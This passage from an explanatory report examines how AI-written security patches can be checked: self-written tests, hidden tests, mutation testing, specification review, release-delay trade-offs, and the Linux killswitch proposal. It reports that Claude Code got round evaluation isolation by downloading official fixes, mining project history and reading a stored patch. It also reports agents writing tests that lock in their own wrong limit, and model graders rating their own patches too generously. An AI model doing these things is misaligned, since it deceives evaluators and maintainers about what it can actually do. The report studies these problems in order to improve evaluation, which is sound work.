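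Generated regression tests can protect an error partly because the tools that write them usually keep only tests that pass on the current code. Suppose the limit in `store_name` should be 15, but an agent's patch sets it to 8 and the agent then writes a test that a nine-letter name must return −1. The test passes, which makes the wrong limit look deliberate. When somebody corrects the limit, the test fails, and the maintainers have to work out whether the test or the new code is wrong. In the study, 83% to 91% of such tests still protected the planted error after several later changes to the project.

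Model-written tests can still be useful when the code is right. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) compares them with older human-written tests on 29 real Python bugs. The model's tests caught 20 and the older tests caught five, but the model had seen a description of each bug and the developers' fix, while the people had written their tests without that bug in mind. The result suggests that a model can write good regression tests once maintainers have a fix they trust, though it doesn't show that a model can judge its own fix.

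Even good tests cover only some inputs, and *When "Correct" Is Not Safe* warns that an agent's patch can pass every test and still contain a vulnerability.

### Separate authors and hidden tests

The simplest remedy is for somebody else to write the tests. This could be a maintainer, the person who reported the flaw, or a second agent that sees the report and the documentation but not the patch. Konstantinou and colleagues got their improvement by changing only the order of work, so this requires little more than another model call. But the independent tests still missed three-quarters of the faults, and a second agent can misread an ambiguous report in the same way as the first. A maintainer's tests are better evidence of intent, but writing them takes up the time that automated patching was supposed to save.

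Maintainers can also hide some tests from the agent so that it cannot write a patch that merely passes them. Among the 34 systems for translating C into Rust that Hassnain surveyed, 25 run test inputs while repairing the translation, but only six of those report results on inputs that the repair process had never used.

Hiding tests from the agent also deprives it of useful feedback. In Chauhan's experiment with cloud configuration files, models repaired far more files when they saw the scanner's results. A project can give the agent most of the tests and keep a few for the final decision. But each time the maintainers tell the agent that it failed a hidden test, they reveal something about that test. An open-source project also publishes its tests eventually, so it needs new hidden ones for the next flaw. Hidden tests should check only behaviour that the agent could have known about, not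 the exact wording of an error message.

The agent must also be unable to reach the hidden material. Le and colleagues describe three cases in which Claude Code found the official fix:

- While repairing a Go package for the xz compression format, it searched the web, downloaded the official fix and followed it.
- For bluemonday, which removes dangerous code from web pages, the project's history was still in the working folder. The bug report mentioned an earlier, related bug, so the agent looked up that fix and copied its approach almost line by line.
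- For PHP's debugger, the evaluators had stored the official patch and the maintainers' test in the same folder as the build instructions. The agent read the folder and made edits identical to the official patch.

These leaks make benchmark scores misleading, because the scores then measure how well an agent can find an existing answer. In ordinary maintenance, copying a correct fix would often be a good idea. Access to the hidden tests is worse for a maintainer, because the agent can tailor its patch to the inputs those tests use. Le and colleagues recommend giving the agent and the evaluator separate folders and running the agent without administrator rights. Evaluators also have to delete the project's history and block network access to keep the agent from finding the official fix. Switching off the agent's search tool is not enough if the agent can still download files from the command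 line.

The evaluator also needs its own copy of the test files to avoid conflicts with the agent's tests like the one in the Fiber case.

### Planting errors to test the tests

Mutation testing measures how many mistakes a set of tests can catch. A tool makes many copies of the program, plants one small error in each copy, and runs the tests on all of them. The mutation score is

score = errors caught / (errors planted − errors that change nothing).

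Three sets of tests can check the correct patch for `store_name`, which limits names to 15 letters. The basic set stores "Ada" and "Linus", in that order, then tries a 100-letter name. The boundary set adds a 15-letter name, which the function should store, and a 16-letter name, which it should reject. The full set also stores "Ada" again at the end. Each test checks both the returned number and the stored name.

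| Planted error | Basic set | Boundary set | Full set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit of 16 | missed | caught | caught |
| Limit of 14 | missed | caught | caught |
| Returns 0 for a long name | caught | caught | caught |
| Returns 1 after storing a name | caught | caught | caught |
| Leaves out the closing zero | missed | missed | caught |
| Score | 2/5 = 40% | 4/5 = 80% | 5/5 = 100% |

The missing zero at the end of a name is hard to catch because C fills a global buffer with zeros when the program starts, so each name ends correctly until a short name follows a longer one. When an error survives the tests, it is often because a test is missing, in this case one that stores a short name after a longer one.

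Suppose the tool also changes `> 15` to `>= 16`. This makes no difference for whole numbers, so no test can catch it, and the formula leaves it out. No program can recognise every such case, so a person may have to check the changes that no test caught. The builds also take machine time. If each planted error in Wireshark needed a full eight-minute build, 100 errors would take about 13 hours, although a project could shorten this by reusing unchanged parts or running the builds in parallel.

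A high mutation score is misleading if the patch is wrong. Suppose an agent writes a patch with the wrong limit of 8, and tests that require an eight-letter name to work and a nine-letter name to fail. Those tests would fail if the limit were changed to 7 or 9, so they could score 100% even though the limit is wrong. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) points out that most evaluations of model-written tests start from code without bugs. Mutation testing therefore works best when a separate author writes the tests.

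The same method can reveal weak specifications. *MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) plants errors in verified Dafny programs and looks for altered programs that still satisfy the specification. In a set of 794 programs, a manual check of some of the undetected errors found five weak specifications, or one for every 241 lines of code examined.

In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) turn such a finding into evidence that anyone can check. They call a specification strong if it allows exactly one result for every permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. To show that a specification is weak, their tool supplies a second program that also satisfies it and an input on which the two programs give different results. For `store_name`, "no write passes the end of the buffer" is weak because the patches with limits of 8 and 15 both satisfy it, but only the patch with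 a limit of 15 stores "Christopher".

To show that a specification is strong, the tool uses Dafny to try to prove, from the specification alone, that two calls with the same input must give the same result. The tool settled 91.3% of 3,910 cases automatically.

A weak specification can be adequate, for example when maintainers would be happy with any sensible wording of an error message. A specification can also be strong but wrong. "Reject every name over 8 bytes and store every other name" leaves no doubt about the result, but it isn't what the maintainers wanted.

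Developers rarely test their own checks by planting errors. The one translation system in the survey by Hassnain that had done so was Heimdall.

### Having a person read the specification

Somebody who knows what the program is for still has to read the specification, since no tool can determine whether 8 or 15 is the right limit. The best available evidence on how well people do this is indirect. In one of the collections that Silva and colleagues studied, people had labelled 218 specifications as strong or weak. They got 20 wrong, and 19 of those were weak specifications they had labelled strong. Readers thus seem to overlook missing requirements more often than they wrongly think a requirement is missing. Maintainers reviewing their own program might do better because they know it well, or worse because they are in a hurry.

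Asking another model to read the specification takes less work than testing it, but is unreliable. In the contest experiment, a model judging the specifications missed 26% of the faulty ones that the tests had caught.

A careful reading takes longer when the specification covers more. A maintainer can read the two sentences about `store_name` in a minute. A proof about a larger component also includes assumptions about the surrounding code, which somebody has to compare with what that code does. Amusuo and colleagues cite a report from Amazon Web Services in which engineers verified about 1,500 lines of code per person-month, although that figure includes the time spent building the proofs.

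Agarwal and colleagues turn specifications into programs that accept or reject particular inputs and results. A tool based on this idea could give maintainers concrete examples, making a specification easier to review without reading formal logic. For `store_name`, the tool could show that the specification allows a 16-letter name as an input, accepts −1 as the result and rejects 0. If an agent had added a precondition that excluded every long name, the tool would report that the 16-letter name was not permitted, and the maintainer would see that the proof did not cover the flaw.

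## Whether stricter checking is worth the delay

Even with a good test or specification, maintainers must decide how much checking to do before they release a patch. Users keep running the vulnerable program during the checks, but a patch released too early may leave the flaw open or break something else.

### Releasing early and releasing late

A bad patch often leaves users no worse off, which is a good reason to release early. Suppose a patch blocks the attack in the bug report but misses another way to reach the same flaw. Attackers now have to find the other way, and the maintainers can release a second patch when somebody notices it. Two more weeks of checking would have left every user open to the original attack in the meantime.

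That argument assumes that somebody notices. People tend to stop looking at a flaw once it has a patch, so a patch that doesn't work can keep the flaw open longer than no patch at all. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026), a study of open-source vulnerabilities that needed several patches, describes one whose complete fix came 18 days late. In another case, the first patch added a faulty check on a device's name, which created a new vulnerability. The study warns that security researchers, too, often assume code is safe once it has a patch, so a bad patch can mislead the people most likely to find the mistake.

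A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw is. Suppose the maintainers of `store_name` publish the one-line check with the wrong limit of 16. An attacker who had never heard of the function can read the diff, see that the buffer holds 16 bytes, and try a 16-letter name. Everyone who installed the patch is still vulnerable, and more people now know how to attack them.

### A break-even delay

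A simple model can show how long a check may take before it does more harm than good. Let

- h be the chance of an attack on any given day;
- d be the number of days the extra check takes;
- L be the loss from an attack;
- p₁ and p₂ be the chances that the patch is bad before and after the extra check;
- C be the harm that a bad patch does.

Releasing now has an expected cost of p₁ × C. Waiting costs about h × d × L in attacks, plus p₂ × C for the bad patches that the check misses. Waiting is therefore worth it when

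h × d × L < (p₁ − p₂) × C.

Suppose, using invented values, that the daily chance of attack (h) is 0.01, that stricter checking lowers the chance of a bad patch from 0.33 (p₁) to 0.10 (p₂), and that a bad patch does half as much harm as an attack. The longest worthwhile delay is then 0.23 × 0.5 / 0.01 = 11.5 days. If the daily chance of attack doubled, the longest worthwhile delay would halve.

| Daily chance of attack | Longest worthwhile delay |
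| --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 115 days |
| 0.01 | 11.5 days |
| 0.1 | 1.15 days, or about 28 hours |

Overnight testing is worth the wait in all three cases. A week of manual review is worth it in the first two, and a two-month proof is worth it only in the first.

The model treats h as constant, but the chance of attack usually rises when the flaw or its fix becomes public. It also uses a single value of C, although a patch that changes the wording of an error message does far less harm than one that leaves the flaw open. And if the check rejects the patch, somebody has to write another, which takes longer than the check.

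Release schedules can turn a short delay into a long one. Microsoft ships most Windows patches on the second Tuesday of each month, so a patch whose check ends a day too late may have to wait another month.

The most serious omission is the time patches spend in a queue. Suppose one reviewer has ten patches and needs two days to check each. Two days is well within the limit of 11.5, but the tenth patch waits 20 days and the average wait is 11 days, which cancels almost all the benefit of checking. With eleven patches, the average wait is 12 days, and checking them all does more harm than checking none. Tests and proof checkers have an advantage because a project can run them on many patches at once.

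### How soon attackers act

In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly Anthropic's models could turn a fix into an attack. They gave each model the diffs of 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine. Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the models, produced its first crashing input in about 12 minutes and its first working exploit in just under an hour. After roughly 12 hours it had exploits for eight of the 18 flaws. It was also given 21 Windows patches without source code, and wrote eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. For comparison, the paper cites a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

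Anthropic ran these tests on its own models with their safeguards switched off. The Firefox exploits worked against the engine alone, and a real attacker would also have to find targets and avoid detection. Even so, the results suggest that users may not have weeks to install a patch before someone can attack them.

Firefox's developers published the security fixes in their source repository a median of 19 days before the release that contained them. Spending 19 days checking a patch puts users at much less risk if the patch is still private than if attackers can already read it. Maintainers should therefore do as much of the checking as they can before they publish the patch, though this is difficult for projects that do all their work in public.

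The tests for a fix can make an attacker's job even easier, because a test that checks whether the vulnerability is gone usually contains an input that triggers it. Xiao and colleagues removed such tests from the diffs they gave the models. Maintainers could also leave these tests out of the published fix and release them after most users have installed it.

Records of real attacks show a less dramatic change. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that attackers exploited 23.43% of the vulnerabilities in its first-half 2026 data on or before the day of publication, down from 28.93% in 2025. All the vulnerabilities in that data are ones attackers have used. The median time from publication to confirmed exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, but the number exploited within 31 days held steady at roughly 200 while the number of newly published flaws grew. Rapid7's *2026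 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) found a sharper rise a year earlier, when the number of newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed attacks rose from 71 to 146 in 2025.

VulnCheck's count allows a rough estimate of h. If about 20,000 flaws became public in those six months, the 2024 rate, then attackers used about 1% of them within a month, or a daily chance of about 0.0003. With the other invented values unchanged, the longest worthwhile delay would be almost a year.

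For a typical flaw, then, there is plenty of time to check the patch. But flaws differ widely from the average, since attackers ignore most of them and start exploiting a few immediately. The average also leaves out undetected attacks. The two sides of this disagreement may partly have different flaws in mind, and a single deadline for all patches would suit neither side. The US cybersecurity agency CISA sets deadlines by risk. According to VulnCheck, CISA's directive sets deadlines as short as three days when, for example, there is evidence of exploitation or attackers could automate the attack.

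Users often take longer to install a patch than any of the checks take to run. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43. A maintainer who skips an overnight test saves users one day out of more than forty.

### The backlog

AI systems now find flaws much faster than people can confirm and fix them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had identified 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, according to its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Reviewers had examined 6,376 of these and confirmed 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, many of them without this review, and maintainers had patched 629, or about 12%.

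Some of the other reports are recent, some may be false alarms, and maintainers will decide that some real flaws are not worth fixing. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) questioned the company's earlier figures, calling it odd that so few flaws had patches and objecting that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. The dashboard now lists a hash of each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, 7,349 in all. Outsiders can later check the published details against these hashes, though a hash doesn't show that the flaw is real.

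Maintainers have little time for extra checks. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update on its programme to find flaws in important software, reports that several maintainers said they were severely short of capacity. Some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to design patches. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. Companies that used Anthropic's Claude Security tool, mostly on their own code, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they were faster largely because they could fix their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

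Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) also says maintainers are stretched because they have to separate real vulnerabilities from plausible false alarms. In one week, the company's engineers used OpenAI's models to submit 64 proposed code changes and 51 bug reports to 19 projects.

The backlog is a good argument against checks that take more of a maintainer's time, but a weaker one against checks that a machine can run. A small patch with a working trigger and test results probably takes less time to review than one with no evidence. If so, the stricter requirement shortens the queue. The agent or its operator would have to do the extra work before the maintainer sees the patch.

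### How often complex patches fail

The value of checking also depends on p₁, the chance that an unchecked patch is bad. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) tried to measure this on six recent flaws that each needed changes in several places. One was Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine.

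The researchers used ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. For each flaw, they wrote nine prompts, some with correct guidance about the cause or fix and some with wrong guidance, and ran each one in three working environments. Each model made 20 attempts at every combination, producing 6,480 patches in total. The researchers removed 400 patches because the model had apparently looked up the official fix, leaving 6,080.

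| Result | Share of patches |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed the flaw cleanly | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Most of the failed patches left the original flaw open. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* reports that 49.3% of all patches had only this problem. Another 2.3% fixed the original flaw but added a new one, and 2.2% added a new flaw without fixing the original.

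More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile. For a flaw in Spring AI, a Java library, the models often blocked particular characters in the user's input. A proper fix would have replaced the component that could run commands hidden in the input. Blocking characters stops the known attack, but another input might still reach that component.

1Password has a commercial interest in these results. It sells password and access-management products and advertises them beside the findings on *Off-by-1 Labs*, its web page for the research unit behind the study. But it released the patches and its testing software, so others can check the work.

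The grading of the patches was unreliable. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile critique that cites the August paper by section, points out that the two models graded the patches, including their own. Their grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time. For Copy Fail, the graders treated the kernel developers' first fix as correct, although it contained an off-by-one error that they corrected in the next change. Of 783 patches for that flaw, 248 repeated the error, and the graders caught 24 of those.

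These mistakes are a good reason to distrust the exact percentages. But they made the patches look better than they were, so they don't undermine the finding that many patches failed. A fairer complaint in the critique is that the study did not measure how often people fix such flaws correctly. The kernel developers' mistake shows that p₂ isn't zero when experts write the patch.

Accounts of the study also differ on how much correct guidance helped. 1Password's page, which mentions updates made in October, gives clean-fix rates of 31% with correct guidance and 15% with incorrect guidance. TechRadar and flyingpenguin, both describing the August version, give 65% and 15.2%. The update may explain the difference, but 1Password does not discuss it there. In the delay model, a 31% clean-fix rate would make p₁ 0.69 and justify a wait of 29.5 days, while a 65% rate would make p₁ 0.35 and justify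 12.5 days. Both results assume that the other invented values hold and that a change in behaviour does as much harm as an open flaw.

The results probably overstate the failure rate for ordinary flaws, since the researchers chose difficult ones and gave the models some wrong guidance. The study also did not include newer models such as Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken*.

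The researchers concluded that an AI-written patch without human review is "a net-negative by a considerable margin", according to TechRadar. The failure rate alone doesn't support that conclusion. If attackers are already using a flaw and no workaround exists, even a patch with a 46% chance of closing it may be worth applying without review. Whether stricter checking is worth the delay depends on h, L and C, which the researchers did not measure.

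### How Google, OpenAI and Anthropic screen their output

The companies that run large patching programmes combine automatic checks with human review. Google has connected CodeMender, its patching agent, to OSS-Fuzz. When the fuzzers find a flaw, CodeMender receives the crash details and the surrounding code, looks for the cause and writes a patch, according to Google's *From finding to fixing*. It then checks that the patch has not broken anything. SiliconANGLE (2025) lists fuzzing and code analysis among CodeMender's checks, besides the language-model judge described earlier. Human researchers must still review every patch, according to SecurityBrief UK.

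OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme in which security engineers review the models' findings before maintainers see them. OpenAI reports 858 findings across 41 projects. It also reports 263 patches, which its teams tested before passing them on. Maintainers accepted 143 of the patches, or 54%. Some of the other 120 may still be under review, so the acceptance rate does not measure how many patches were wrong.

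Anthropic pays outside firms to reproduce many of the flaws before it reports them, and counts a flaw as patched only once the maintainers release a fix. In comments that 1Password published, Anthropic recommended running the patched program instead of only inspecting the code, and keeping experts as the final reviewers for now.

Final human review limits p₂, but it also creates the queue described earlier. Tim Jarrett of Veracode, which sells software-security tools, suggested a compromise to CyberScoop. A different automated tool would examine each patch, and in perhaps 90% of cases a person would only confirm that its result looked good. Reviewers could then spend their time on the remaining patches. This would shorten the queue, but it relies on the second tool to recognise difficult cases. The grading errors in 1Password's study suggest that another language model would not be enough,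 and that the tool should run the patched program on real inputs.

### Disabling the vulnerable function first

Maintainers can avoid both an unchecked patch and a long wait by first disabling the vulnerable function, then releasing a tested fix, and later proving or rewriting the code if it is important enough. *Talos* (2017), first presented in 2016, is an early system for adding workarounds that temporarily disable vulnerable functions.

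In May 2026 Sasha Levin, who helps maintain the stable Linux kernel, proposed a feature called killswitch. An administrator enters the name of a function and an error code, and the kernel returns that error whenever anything calls the function, without running the function's code. The setting takes effect immediately and lasts until the next restart. In a reply, Moore (2026), in *[PATCH] killswitch*, quotes Levin's argument that many recent flaws were in features that few people use, and that for most users, losing such a feature for a day does less harm than running a kernel with a known flaw.

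A workaround is easy to check because it does not have to preserve the function's behaviour. If `store_name` always returned −1, no name could overflow the buffer, but the function would also reject valid names such as "Ada". As with the one-line check, a caller that ignored the return value might display the previous user's name.

Disabling a function can also create a new flaw. One developer on the kernel mailing list pointed out that an administrator could use killswitch on a function that enforces security rules. If such a function always returned 0, which means "allowed", the kernel would accept requests it should refuse. Levin opposed a fixed list of permitted functions because it would take the decision away from users. A list of functions that nobody may disable would prevent the developer's examples and leave users most of their freedom.

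Another contributor, Brandon, objected to the whole idea and argued that developers should patch flaws the right way however long it takes. That objection would be strong if killswitch replaced the real fix, but TechRadar's *Experts propose Linux kernel "killswitch" following worrying recent security issues* describes it as a stopgap, which was still under review at the time. The proposal also added 1,451 lines, which kernel developers would have to review before anyone could rely on them in an emergency.

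Some tools, such as *CodeMechanic* (2026), aim for a narrower workaround that blocks only the harmful operation. Reviewers examined 51 CodeMechanic patches that had stopped the original trigger. They judged 34 acceptable, and only 17 of those were equivalent to the developers' own repair. Some of the others prevented the memory error but could silently mishandle malformed input. Such patches may be good enough for a few days, but maintainers should not treat them as the final fix.

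A workaround gives maintainers more time by lowering h, the daily chance of attack. Suppose it cuts h from 0.1 to 0.01 but disables a feature, which adds a loss to users of 0.5% of L per day. The expected loss from waiting is then 1.5% of L per day, and the longest worthwhile delay rises from 1.15 days to 0.115 / 0.015, or about 7.7 days, which is enough for thorough tests and a human review.

### Which flaws suit each stage

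| Stage | Typical time | Suitable flaws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workaround | Hours | Public flaws in features that most users can do without |
| Tested fix | A day to a few weeks | Most flaws, especially those with a trigger and a clear intended result |
| Proof or rewrite | Weeks or months | Repeated memory errors in critical code that reads untrusted data |

A flaw that isn't yet public usually doesn't need a workaround. Announcing a workaround shows attackers which function to study, so the maintainers do better to prepare and test the full fix in private. Copy Fail is a better candidate for a workaround, because the flaw was public and affected a part of the kernel that Levin's proposal lists among features few users need. A workaround would also have protected users from the consequences of a hurried first fix.

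If attackers are using the flaw and nobody can disable the function, the maintainers may have to release a fix after only a night of testing. They can reduce the harm of false assurance if they keep fuzzing it after the release and tell users that testing continues and a second patch may follow. Users who rely on a workaround should keep it until this testing ends, and those who use killswitch have to set it again after every restart.

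A proof or a rewrite in Rust should come after the tested fix, so that users have some protection in the meantime. For a missing permission check, only the proof is worth considering, since Rust does not rule out such flaws. For a rarely used program with good tests and only one known flaw, the maintainers can reasonably stop at the tested fix and move on to the next report.
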